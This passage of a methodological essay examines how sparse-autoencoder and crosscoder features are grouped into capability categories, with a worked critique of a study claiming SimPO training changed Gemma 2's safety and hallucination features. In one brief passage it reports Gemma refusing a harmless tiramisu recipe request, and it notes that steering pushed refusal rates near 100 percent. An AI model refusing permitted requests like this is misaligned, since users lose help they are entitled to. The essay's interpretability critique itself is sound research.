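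Category counts may be more stable than individual features. Two dictionaries could divide the topic of refusals differently and still each have about 50 features for it. To test this, researchers would have to train several dictionaries on the same model, label them in the same way, and compare the category counts. This check is still needed when a crosscoder is used to compare two models. The models then share one dictionary, but a different seed could still change how many of its features represent a concept that only one of the models has.

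## Grouping features into capability categories

To count features by type, researchers need categories, each a named set of features with a rule for what belongs in it. A taxonomy is the full list of categories, with any broader classes that contain them. A capability is something a model can do, such as translate French or find a bug in a program, and we measure it by how well the model does on a task. Features are part of the model's internal activity, so anyone who names a category after a capability assumes that this activity is connected to success at the task.

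### Topics, functions and abilities

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a label for things that share some property. The features in a category may share the topic of the text that activates them, a function inside the model, or a link to an ability that the model shows in its behavior. A category called "arithmetic" could therefore contain features that activate on sums in textbooks, features that carry a digit from one column to the next, or features whose removal makes the model worse at sums. Functions and abilities also don't match one to one. A feature that detects negation may help with both translation and logic puzzles, and each of those abilities needs many other functions.

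The category name "hallucination detection" could mean any of the three. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 100 documents that contain false statements and on 10 of 100 accurate ones. Many of the false statements may be myths that the documents go on to correct, and the feature may respond to phrases like "contrary to popular belief", which a model is unlikely to write when it makes something up. If the feature is active on 12 of 100 false answers by the model and 11 of 100 true ones, it can't detect the model's own errors, even though it separates the two sets of documents well.

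Even if a feature separates the model's true answers from its false ones, it might be useful only to an outside observer. The model can detect its own errors only if later parts of the network use the feature, for example to express doubt. If they use it this way, suppressing the feature should make the model express doubt less often when it is wrong.

A category based on one set of errors may not fit another. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grouped features by how they respond across many tasks and compared the groups' activity in truthful and hallucinated answers by Gemma 2 2B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a group called "Country Identification" was more active in hallucinated answers, by 39.3 units. On NQ-Open, which asks direct factual questions, the same group was more active in truthful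 answers, by 39.7 units. Someone with only the TruthfulQA results might have classed this group as a cause of hallucination. A broader capability, "Verification", was more active in truthful answers on both datasets, but the difference was 11.8 on TruthfulQA and only 3.6 on NQ-Open.

Sun and colleagues also built a hallucination detector from such differences. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 over six datasets for Gemma 2 2B and 0.84 for a version of Gemma 2 9B, higher than the methods they compared it with. The activations therefore contain information about errors, but the detector doesn't show that the model itself uses that information. Raising some of these groups and suppressing others made the model's answers more accurate, which is better evidence that the groups affect its accuracy.

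Grouping can also start from behavior. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that combine a word's context with the probabilities that two models give the word. They kept the features that marked text where one model clearly predicted better. For example, larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling, and chat-trained models were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue. These groups reflect only the ability to predict words, and they don't show how either model works internally.

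The five-category list that Guo and colleagues used mixes different kinds of category. "Semantic", "syntactic" and "lexical" describe text, while a feature counts as "prediction" if its activity correlates above 0.5 with a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word. A feature could easily fit both "prediction" and one of the text categories, and the category totals then depend on which one the labeler gives priority.

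### Ways of forming groups

The members of a group have different things in common depending on how researchers formed it:

| Method | What the members share |
|---|---|
| A language model applies a fixed list | Labels or examples that seem to fit the same name |
| A language model proposes its own list | A theme that the model noticed in one batch of features |
| Clustering of label embeddings | Labels with similar wording or meaning |
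| Clustering of feature directions | Similar changes to the model's state |
| Clustering by joint activity | Activity in the same texts or on the same tokens |

A fixed list of categories makes it possible to compare models. But its author has to choose the categories before seeing the features, and a feature that fits none of them ends up in the nearest category or in "other".

A list that a language model proposes will fit the features better, but it depends on which features are in the batch. A batch with fifty features about cooking and one about fraud may produce separate categories for baking and frying but none for crime. The instructions can also fail to specify how to group features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a prompt requesting clusters of features that track "similar concepts, syntactical roles, or semantic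 meanings". Under that prompt, a feature for plural nouns in recipes could be grouped with either other plurals or food.

Embeddings turn each label into a vector, so a program can group labels by similarity. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did this for features of Gemma 2 2B, forming 10, 30 or 90 groups and naming each with its five most characteristic words. Mistakes in the labels carry over to the groups. One feature in an environmental group had a label about plants, but it was also active on "plant" meaning a factory. A user who looked for features active on names like Superman and Batman found some in groups named "technical", "medical" and "scientific", and at least one of these had no clear meaning.

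The result also depends on the embedding model. Grindrod discusses Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection to theories that define meaning by similarity, which is that two words can be close in one space and far apart in another. Similarly, "bank fraud" may be nearer to "mortgages" in one embedding and to "identity theft" in another.

The other two methods don't use labels. Clustering by direction compares features' decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that this doesn't test whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

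To cluster by joint activity, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block of 256 tokens. They tried several measures of association, including the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{M\,m_{ij} - m_i\,m_j}{\sqrt{m_i\,m_j\,(M-m_i)(M-m_j)}}$$

Here $M$ is the total number of blocks, $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the numbers of blocks in which features $i$ and $j$ are active, and $m_{ij}$ is the number in which both are active. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The groups match kinds of document, as we would expect when features are grouped by the documents they occur in together. A group that is active on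 mathematics papers is not necessarily what the model uses to do mathematics.

### Why the methods disagree

Whether two features are grouped together can depend on block size. Suppose one feature is active on "Monday" and another on "Tuesday". Out of 1,000 blocks, each feature is active in 100, and both are active in 80. Phi is then 0.78, a strong association. If we count single tokens instead, the two are never active together and phi is just below zero, about the same as for two unrelated features.

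Features often cover neighboring parts of one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colors and temperatures as curved shapes, with each feature covering only part of a shape. The study took three features for each concept and tested whether five similarity measures would group them correctly. Two measures of joint activity separated the groups most cleanly. One was how often a feature is active when another is. The other was a statistical model that estimates the direct dependence between two features after accounting for the rest, and treats features that consistently exclude each other as related. Decoder similarity failed to recover the groups, though the test used only nine features.

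Other results suggest that features with similar directions tend to have similar activity. Leask and colleagues compared features from two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that, among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how similar their activations were. But a broad category such as safety has to include many features that are much less alike than these pairs. Li, Michaud and colleagues found that groups based on direction and groups based on joint activity overlapped 954 standard deviations more than chance would produce. With 16,000 features, though, even a weak overlap would be many standard deviations from chance.

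Labels and joint activity can also disagree because people often write about different topics in the same document. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for features that tend to occur in the same documents but have dissimilar labels. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. Clustering by joint activity could put religion and insults in one group, while clustering by label would separate them. The joint activity here reflects what people write in comments, so it doesn't show that the model has a single capability for both.

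### Choices that change the totals

Whatever the method, researchers have to decide whether a feature can belong to several categories. Suppose 10 of 100 features concern only safety and another 20 concern both safety and code, such as a feature for refusals to write malware. If each feature gets only one category, safety's share can be anything from 10 to 30 percent, depending on where the labeler puts the 20 shared features. If features can have several categories, safety's share is 30 percent, but the shares of all categories can add up to more than 100 percent. Researchers can also divide each feature among categories by probability. When Guo and colleagues did this, their results did not change qualitatively, though they had only five broad categories.

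Whether the "other" category is included in the total changes every other category's share. If 30 of 200 features concern safety and 100 are "other", safety's share is 15 percent with "other" included and 30 percent without it. Some features may also be missing before anyone sorts them. Jiang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features from Goodfire but found existing descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest the company may have removed many harmful features. A count of safety-related features based on those descriptions could be seriously wrong.

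There is no single right number of categories either. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) looked for types of reasoning without a preset list. It trained dictionaries of only 5 to 50 features on sentences, so that each feature had to stand for a broad type. Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose 270, which had the best combined score for how cohesive the clusters were, how good their descriptions were and how little their functions overlapped. They call this an intermediate scale, but it is near the top of the range they tried, and weighting the three parts of the score differently could have led to a different number.

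Narrower categories contain fewer features, so small changes look large as percentages. Two extra features increase a safety category of 30 features by 7 percent, but they double a privacy category of two. Broader categories can hide such changes, or hide opposite changes in the narrower categories they contain.

If a taxonomy has levels, we can also test whether the features behave accordingly. Grandien and colleagues require, among other things, that a feature for a general concept $p$ be active whenever a feature for a more specific concept $c$ is. They measure this as

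$$P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$$

where $A = 1$ means that the feature is active. A feature for tennis should be active on every picture that activates the one for tennis rackets. In dictionaries trained on visual data, absorption systematically weakened these hierarchies, both when it switched the general feature off and when a strong specific feature merely reduced the general one's activity. A hierarchy can therefore make perfect sense as a list of words without describing how the features work.

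Researchers can also add up activity instead of counting features. Mai and colleagues measured how much the activity in a category $C$ changed when they added their warning against false connections to the prompt:

$$\Delta_C = \sum_{k \in C} (w_k - o_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the average activity of feature $k$ with the warning and $o_k$ is its average activity without it. This measure gives very active features more weight than a count would. But a category with 200 features can show a bigger change than one with five just because it is larger. Also, if one feature rises by 50 while another falls by 50, the category seems not to have changed.

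### Comparing two groupings

The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings of the same features agree. It considers every pair of features and asks whether each labeler put the two together. If labeler A puts $n_A$ pairs together, labeler B puts $n_B$ together, and $n_{AB}$ of these pairs are the same, then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{n_{AB} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + n_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{N(N-1)/2}$$

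where $N$ is the number of features and $E$ is the number of shared pairs we would expect by chance, given the sizes of the groups. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose one labeler sorts six features into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another sorts them into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. There are 15 pairs. The first labeler puts six of them together and the second puts three together. They share two, {1,2} and {5,6}. Chance would produce 6 × 3/15 = 1.2 shared pairs, so

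$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{2 - 1.2}{4.5 - 1.2} = \frac{0.8}{3.3} \approx 0.24$$

Without the correction, the result looks much better. The labelers agree on ten of the 15 pairs (67 percent), putting the two features in the same category for two pairs and in different categories for eight.

Unlike kappa, the index doesn't require the labelers to use the same category names, so it also works for clusters without names. But this means two labelers who form identical groups get a score of 1 even if one names a group "safety" and the other names it "customer service". The index also falls when one labeler only splits a group into smaller ones. If the second labeler had chosen {1,2,3}, {4,5} and {6}, that would not contradict the first grouping, but the score would be 0.71.

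Large categories dominate the score because they contain many more pairs of features. A language category with 500 features contains 124,750 pairs, while a safety category with 20 contains 190. Two labelers could disagree about every safety feature and still get a high score, so safety needs to be scored separately here too.

### Construct validity

Agreement on how to group features doesn't make the groups' names accurate. A category also needs construct validity, which means it should predict the behavior its name implies and not unrelated behavior. Suppose suppressing a model's "refusal" features lowers its refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 40 percent, but its arithmetic score only from 80 to 78 percent. This result supports the name. If the arithmetic score instead falls to 35 percent, the features affect the model's performance more generally, and "refusal" is a misleading name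 for them.

Some features would fail the second half of this test for almost any category. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) excluded features that are active on a lot of text, after early experiments in which removing them made the output incoherent. Removing such features could lower the score on almost any task, so a researcher who tested only one task might mistake them for the source of the ability it measures.

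Sun and colleagues found that suppressing the groups of features they had linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing groups they had not linked to it. However, they had also used the effects of interventions to choose those links, so the test is partly circular unless it used separate data. In another experiment, steering raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3 to 98.6 percent. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so this result needs to be read alongside the model's answers to harmless requests.

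An intervention can also succeed without testing the categories. Mai and colleagues reduced conspiracy-like reasoning in open models by steering with the features whose activity had changed most, regardless of category. The result supports their method of choosing features more than it supports the category names.

A match is harder to explain away when researchers predicted it in advance. Before looking at their own results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier neuroscience research programs to define five subcategories of meaning, such as emotion and spatial relations, and to predict which brain regions each would match best. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. The study used brain activity rather than model capabilities, but the same procedure would work for capabilities. Researchers could write down which test scores a category should track, and which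 it should not, before they measure anything.

### Whether human categories fit

The main argument for human categories is that people have to use the results. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will help with fraud can't use "group 143" until someone describes it in familiar terms. Shared names also let people compare models that have different features and decide in advance what to look for. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, select features whose labels resemble a phrase such as "tone" and use only those to sort documents. People can also make testable predictions from the name "fraud", but not from a group number.

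*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing human words are not enough to understand AI because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, perhaps because it had recognized a pattern that people had no concept for. Researchers later found unfamiliar concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. People may therefore be able to learn a machine's concept even if they don't yet have a word for it.

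A more common problem for feature categories is that a human word fits only roughly. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. They also warn of confirmation bias, since researchers like to find human-like concepts in models. A fixed list of categories may make this worse, because a labeler whose list includes "deception" has a reason to look for features that fit it and nowhere to record a concept the list leaves out.

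Researchers have proposed teaching models new words. In one experiment, they trained a new word to stand for answers that Google's Gemma rates as good, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt used the new word to ask for extremely "good" ones, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The difference in scores is modest, but it suggests that a category called "answer quality" could reflect a different standard in the model from that of a safety team that wants some requests refused.

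*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both human and machine concepts as sets of data points. It shows that the match between them can be many to many, and that finding the best feature for a concept need not agree with finding the best concept for a feature. For example, the best available feature for "dogs" might be one that is active on all pets, while the best concept for that feature is "pets". Sorting features into categories means finding a concept for each feature, but an auditor who looks for "the deception feature" starts with the concept, so the two may pair features and concepts differently.

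Defenders of ordinary language argue that the gap between models' concepts and ours will close as models improve, since models already share far more of our concepts than they used to. Hewitt and colleagues answer that superhuman systems will probably widen it, because they will do things we can't yet understand. Neither trend is certain, and an auditor has to deal with the model as it is now. Defenders also argue that we can describe any concept with existing words if we use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but object that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. If so, human language may be adequate for explaining individual features even where it fails for categories, whose names are usually only a word or two long.

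## A worked case: what preference training changed in Gemma 2

In a study presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, Boughorbel and colleagues used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B to draw conclusions about how a training method called SimPO had changed the model's capabilities. Their headline results are that SimPO strengthened safety mechanisms by 32.8 percent and instruction following by 151.7 percent, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5 percent. Each percentage is based on very few features, and the paper gives enough detail for readers to work out how many.

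### What SimPO does

SimPO is a form of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, train the model to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

on average. Here $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer $y_w$ after the prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the preferred answer has a higher average log probability per token than the rejected one, by more than a margin set by $\gamma$ and $\beta$. An older method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), doesn't divide by length, and measures each answer's probability relative to what the model gave it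 before training.

The instruction-tuned Gemma model wrote up to five answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model judged which were better. Training took about 100 minutes on eight H100 chips, according to Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*. Afterwards, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts, rose from 51.1 to 72.4 percent. Its scores barely changed on grade-school math problems (87.4 to 88.0 percent) and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (72.7 to 72.2 percent).

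### Finding features that only one model has

Boughorbel and colleagues trained crosscoders on layer 20 of the models, with 114,688 features each and 200 million tokens of web text and chat logs. To see whether a feature belongs to one model or both, a crosscoder user can compare the lengths of its two decoder directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{(2)}\| - \|d_j^{(1)}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{(1)}\|, \|d_j^{(2)}\|\right)}\right)$$

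The result is 0.5 if the directions are equally long, 1 if only the second model has one, and 0 if only the first does. A feature usually counts as exclusive to one model if its value is below 0.1 or above 0.9. At 0.9, the shorter direction is a fifth as long as the longer one.

Minder and colleagues call the two artifacts of the standard sparsity penalty described earlier complete shrinkage (the base model's direction goes to zero) and latent decoupling (other features take its place). Their check, latent scaling, takes the feature's direction $d_j$ in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activations $h^m$ of each model $m$:

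$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j - h^m(x_i)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j \cdot h^m(x_i)}{\|d_j\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for a feature both models share.

Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) and activations of 1 and 2 on two texts. If the fine-tuned model's activation vectors are (1, 3) and (2, −1), then $\beta^{\text{tuned}}$ is (1 + 4)/5 = 1. If the base model's are (0.5, 3) and (1, −1), then $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is (0.5 + 2)/5 = 0.5. The base model therefore has the concept at half strength, even if the crosscoder gave it a direction of length zero. To find out why the crosscoder did so, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the base model's activations. A concept lost to shrinkage appears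 in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a decoupled concept appears in the part it did reconstruct.

In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in a standard crosscoder failed this check, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. To test whether the BatchTopK features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent.

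Boughorbel and colleagues used both BatchTopK and latent scaling, so these artifacts are probably not their main problem. But as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model has started to use in new places. The claim that SimPO "acquired" its features is therefore hard to justify.

### No difference in the direct comparison

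Boughorbel and colleagues first trained one crosscoder on the instruction-tuned model and the SimPO model, and found no features exclusive to either. For most features, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ was between 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter of the feature's two directions was at least 60 percent as long as the longer one. They suggest that SimPO adjusts surface-level preferences without creating fundamentally new representations. On their conference poster, they add that BatchTopK may also have contributed to this result.

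They then compared each model separately with the pretrained base model. One crosscoder gave 113 features exclusive to the instruction-tuned model, and the other gave 92 exclusive to the SimPO model. All the headline percentages come from comparing these two sets.

This design has a serious weakness, because the two sets come from separately trained dictionaries, and a new random seed alone can change many of a dictionary's features. To know how much of the difference between 113 and 92 is due to SimPO, we would need to train the crosscoder for the instruction-tuned model twice and see how much its list changes between runs. The paper has no such comparison.

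The benchmark scores clearly changed, so the null result doesn't prove that SimPO changed nothing inside the model. A standard crosscoder may not be sensitive enough to detect such a small change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the training to narrow fine-tuning, uses data that includes responses from both models, and tests the resulting features by steering. If a method like this found SimPO features in a direct comparison, that would be much better evidence than two separate lists.

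### Labels and categories

Boughorbel and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the documents that most activated each exclusive feature and prompted it to find their common themes, write a label of one to five words and a longer description, and rate its confidence. They used a second prompt to group the descriptions into 30 categories, which they then combined into seven classes. They had first tried ordinary linguistic categories but found them too narrow.

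The comparison is lopsided because Claude derived the taxonomy from the SimPO features. A theme that occurred only among the instruction-tuned model's features would have had no category of its own. The paper doesn't report a second labeler, a measure of agreement, scores for the explanations, or how often Claude's confidence was low.

Since the labels come from top-activating documents, they support only claims about topic, but several category names describe what the model does. In the taxonomy, "hallucination detection" means identifying when the model is generating fabricated information. Minder and colleagues found a feature in the smaller Gemma that activates when the user says something false. A labeler could easily put a feature like that under hallucination detection, although it has nothing to do with the model's own errors.

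### The counts behind the percentages

The paper reports each category's share of the features but not the count. We can recover the counts because only certain fractions give the published shares. All the shares fit a total of 112 features for the instruction-tuned model and 89 for the SimPO model. The totals in the text, 113 and 92, don't fit, so a few features probably dropped out during labeling. Safety accounts for 18 of the 112 features (16.07 percent) in the instruction-tuned model and 19 of the 89 (21.35 percent) in the SimPO model.

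The counts and tests below were therefore reconstructed and don't appear in the paper. The last two columns show what the reported change would have been if Claude had put one fewer or one more SimPO feature in the category, with the total still at 89.

| Category or class | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Reported change | Fisher's exact test | One fewer | One more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
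| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | p = 0.36 | +25.8% | +39.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | p = 0.59 | +25.8% | +61.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% | p = 0.41 | +88.8% | +214.6% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% | p = 0.39 | −58.1% | −30.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% | p = 0.39 | −100% | −37.1% |

The "enhanced safety mechanisms" amount to one extra feature. Most of the 32.8 percent rise comes from the drop in total features from 112 to 89, which would raise the share of any category with the same count in both models by 25.8 percent. The paper also reports rises for two categories that lost features. Format and structure control is up 4.9 percent, although its count fell from 12 to 10, and information processing is up 6.0 percent, although its count fell from 19 to 16.

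Of the 201 features, 37 concern safety. Fisher's exact test shows that if we divided all 201 at random into groups of 112 and 89, a split of the safety features at least as unlikely as the real one would occur 36 percent of the time. None of the five changes comes close to the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance. The SimPO model would have needed eight instruction-following features to reach it, which the paper would have reported as a rise of 403 percent.

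The small changes don't add up to a clear pattern across the taxonomy. A chi-squared test on all seven classes gives 2.17 with six degrees of freedom (p = 0.90), so about nine in ten random shuffles would make the two models look at least as different as they do here.

These tests wrongly treat the features as independent draws. The SimPO model was trained from the instruction-tuned one, so many features on the two lists probably correspond. A paired test on matched features might detect changes that these tests miss. Despite the high p-values, we can't determine from these counts whether SimPO affected safety or hallucination.

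### Categories and classes

The direction of a change can also depend on the level of the taxonomy. Instruction following rises by 151.7 percent, but the class that contains it, user interaction management, falls by 13.5 percent. The class went from 16 features to 11, mainly because query classification fell from 10 to 5. Someone who reported only classes would conclude that SimPO had made the model worse at handling user requests.

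One sentence in the paper's abstract combines figures for two whole classes, safety (+32.8 percent) and multilingual capabilities (+43.8 percent), with a figure for a single category, instruction following. Within safety, all the growth was in sexual content filtering, which went from five features to seven. The other five safety categories together fell from 13 to 12.

Factual verification, a category similar to hallucination detection, covers checking whether claims match the available information. Its share of features rose by 88.8 percent, as its count went from two to three. If we merge the two categories, the count falls from six to four and the share falls by 16.1 percent, instead of one share rising sharply and the other falling sharply. The poster lists factual verification among SimPO's gains and also concludes that SimPO sacrifices "factual robustness". Both statements follow from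 the percentages, but it is hard to see how both could describe the model.

### Comparison with behavior

The two models have ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Boughorbel and colleagues list the ratings by type of prompt, with and without an adjustment for style. These are the changes from the instruction-tuned model to the SimPO model:

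| Type of prompt | Change in rating | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Math | +10 | −12 |
| German | +34 | +27 |
| Chinese | +40 | +27 |

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the adjustment. The site estimates each model's strength $s$ from the votes, and style control adds a term for differences in style between the two answers:

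$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

Here $z$ holds the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each. Length had by far the largest weight.

Code features fell by 28.1 percent (from seven to four), yet the coding rating rose, even with style control. Boughorbel and colleagues say that a 17.4 percent fall in technical capabilities such as code and math is reflected in the LMArena scores. But the taxonomy has no category for math, and the 17.4 percent figure is for the whole class of specialized capabilities, which also includes role-play, creative writing and the model's descriptions of itself. Of the 11 features the class lost, five were about self-reference and three about code.

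The math rating did fall with LMSYS's adjustment, so the paper may be right that SimPO made the model slightly worse at math. But LMSYS warns that the adjustment is observational. In its example, writing out the reasoning makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better, so controlling for length can remove some real quality. The slight rise on grade-school problems also counts against a general decline.

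Instruction following had the largest headline change, but its rating rose less than the overall rating. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point lead means winning about 51.7 percent of comparisons. The evidence looks better for the paper if "instruction following" means what Meng and colleagues use it to mean, doing well on open-ended benchmarks like AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO helped a great deal. But the taxonomy's narrower definition concerns specific instructions and constraints. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) measured something closer to that on a different model, using 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. SimPO raised the share of prompts on which the model met the constraints only from 52.7 to 54.0 percent, and DPO raised it to 54.9 percent.

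The gains in German and Chinese fit the rise in linguistic features, but one extra feature can't explain much. Boughorbel and colleagues also report that performance in Japanese and Korean got worse on LMArena, which did not show up in the features. They suggest that the crosscoders' training data may have had too little text in those languages.

The paper has no behavioral test of safety, since neither the LMArena categories nor the benchmarks for these Gemma models measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Preference training can reduce refusals. When *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with votes from Chatbot Arena to two versions of another model, refusals across three sets of prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in one version and 6.8 in the other. SimPO could have affected Gemma differently, since it is a different method and used different preference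 data, but we can't assume it made the model safer.

There is little direct evidence on hallucination either. After SimPO training, Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 51.7 to 60.7 percent. Its score on grade-school math fell from 68.7 to 50.7 percent, unlike Gemma's. These differences support Boughorbel and colleagues' caution that their patterns may not hold for other models or training methods. Their other stated limit, mentioned earlier, is that the analysis can't establish what caused any difference in performance.

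### The DPO results

Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Gemma that Meng and colleagues had trained with DPO. They conclude that DPO improved quality control and interaction with users at the expense of safety and language. The DPO shares fit a total of 109 features:

| Class | Instruction-tuned (of 112) | DPO (of 109) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 9 | +32% |
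| User interaction management | 16 | 20 | +28% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 14 | +20% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 16 | −9% |
| Specialized capabilities | 32 | 28 | −10% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 6 | −12% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | −13% |

The totals are almost equal, so the percentages are at least close to the changes in the counts. But the safety category lost only two features and the language category only one. The chi-squared test gives p = 0.96, so these two sets of features are even more alike than the previous two.

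They see the different profile for DPO as evidence that the method works in general, but noise would also produce a different profile for each model. The DPO and SimPO models also perform very similarly, scoring 58.9 and 59.1 percent on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark and the same on MMLU. These scores give no reason to expect a real difference in safety, though they don't rule one out.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) also studied what preference training does to Gemma 2. It trained an adapter to steer the features of a sparse autoencoder, then looked at which ones the adapter amplified most. In the 2B model, these were mainly about style and document structure, including features for em dashes. The list for the 9B model was more mixed, with French instructions, medical statistics and software licenses, but it also leaned towards structure and formatting. Safety isn't prominent in either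 list, though the method is too different for a direct comparison.

### A source of hypotheses

The strongest argument for the method is that it can suggest differences nobody thought to test. Benchmarks and probes cover only what their designers had in mind. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property in a model's activations. Boughorbel and colleagues tried about 100 probing datasets on small models and found that the models did well on so many datasets that it was hard to tell the models apart. A crosscoder doesn't require a list of properties chosen in advance. The differences it suggests don't have to be statistically significant for this purpose, because a hypothesis only has to be worth testing.

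Crosscoders can also pass some demanding checks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* took a steering vector for a persona in Llama, found without the crosscoder, and used the crosscoder to translate it into a vector for Qwen, which still worked. This suggests that the shared features do correspond across the two models, but it doesn't validate any category of exclusive features.

The Gemma study suggests several testable hypotheses. If SimPO weakened the model's ability to notice its own errors, the SimPO model should express doubt less often when it is wrong, and suppressing the instruction-tuned model's four "hallucination detection" features should have a similar effect. If SimPO strengthened the filtering of sexual content, the model should refuse more requests for it without refusing more harmless requests. Boughorbel and colleagues have released their crosscoders and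 data, so other researchers could run these tests or relabel the features.

There may be easier ways to get such ideas. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares methods based on sparse autoencoders with a simpler approach, in which a language model describes how two models' behavior differs. It evaluates the proposed differences by whether they generalize, how interesting they are and how abstract they are, and finds the simpler approach competitive. That approach also starts from what the models actually wrote, which is an advantage when making a claim about safety.

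## Whether category-level conclusions survive a change of labeler or taxonomy

The Gemma percentages came from one labeler, one taxonomy and one trained dictionary for each pair of models, and other researchers could reasonably have chosen any of these differently. A category-level conclusion survives such a change if the difference between the models keeps its sign, its approximate size, and its rank among the differences in other categories. It can also survive in part. For example, if the share of safety features rises by 33 percent with one labeler and by 8 percent with another, we can still say that it rose, but not that it rose by a third.

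### How labeling errors distort a share

A labeler can leave out features that belong in a category and include others that don't. Sensitivity ($\mathrm{Se}$) is the proportion of the category's true members that the labeler puts there. Specificity ($\mathrm{Sp}$) is the proportion of all other features that the labeler correctly keeps out. If the category's true share is $p$, its observed share is on average

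$$q = \mathrm{Se}\cdot p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$$

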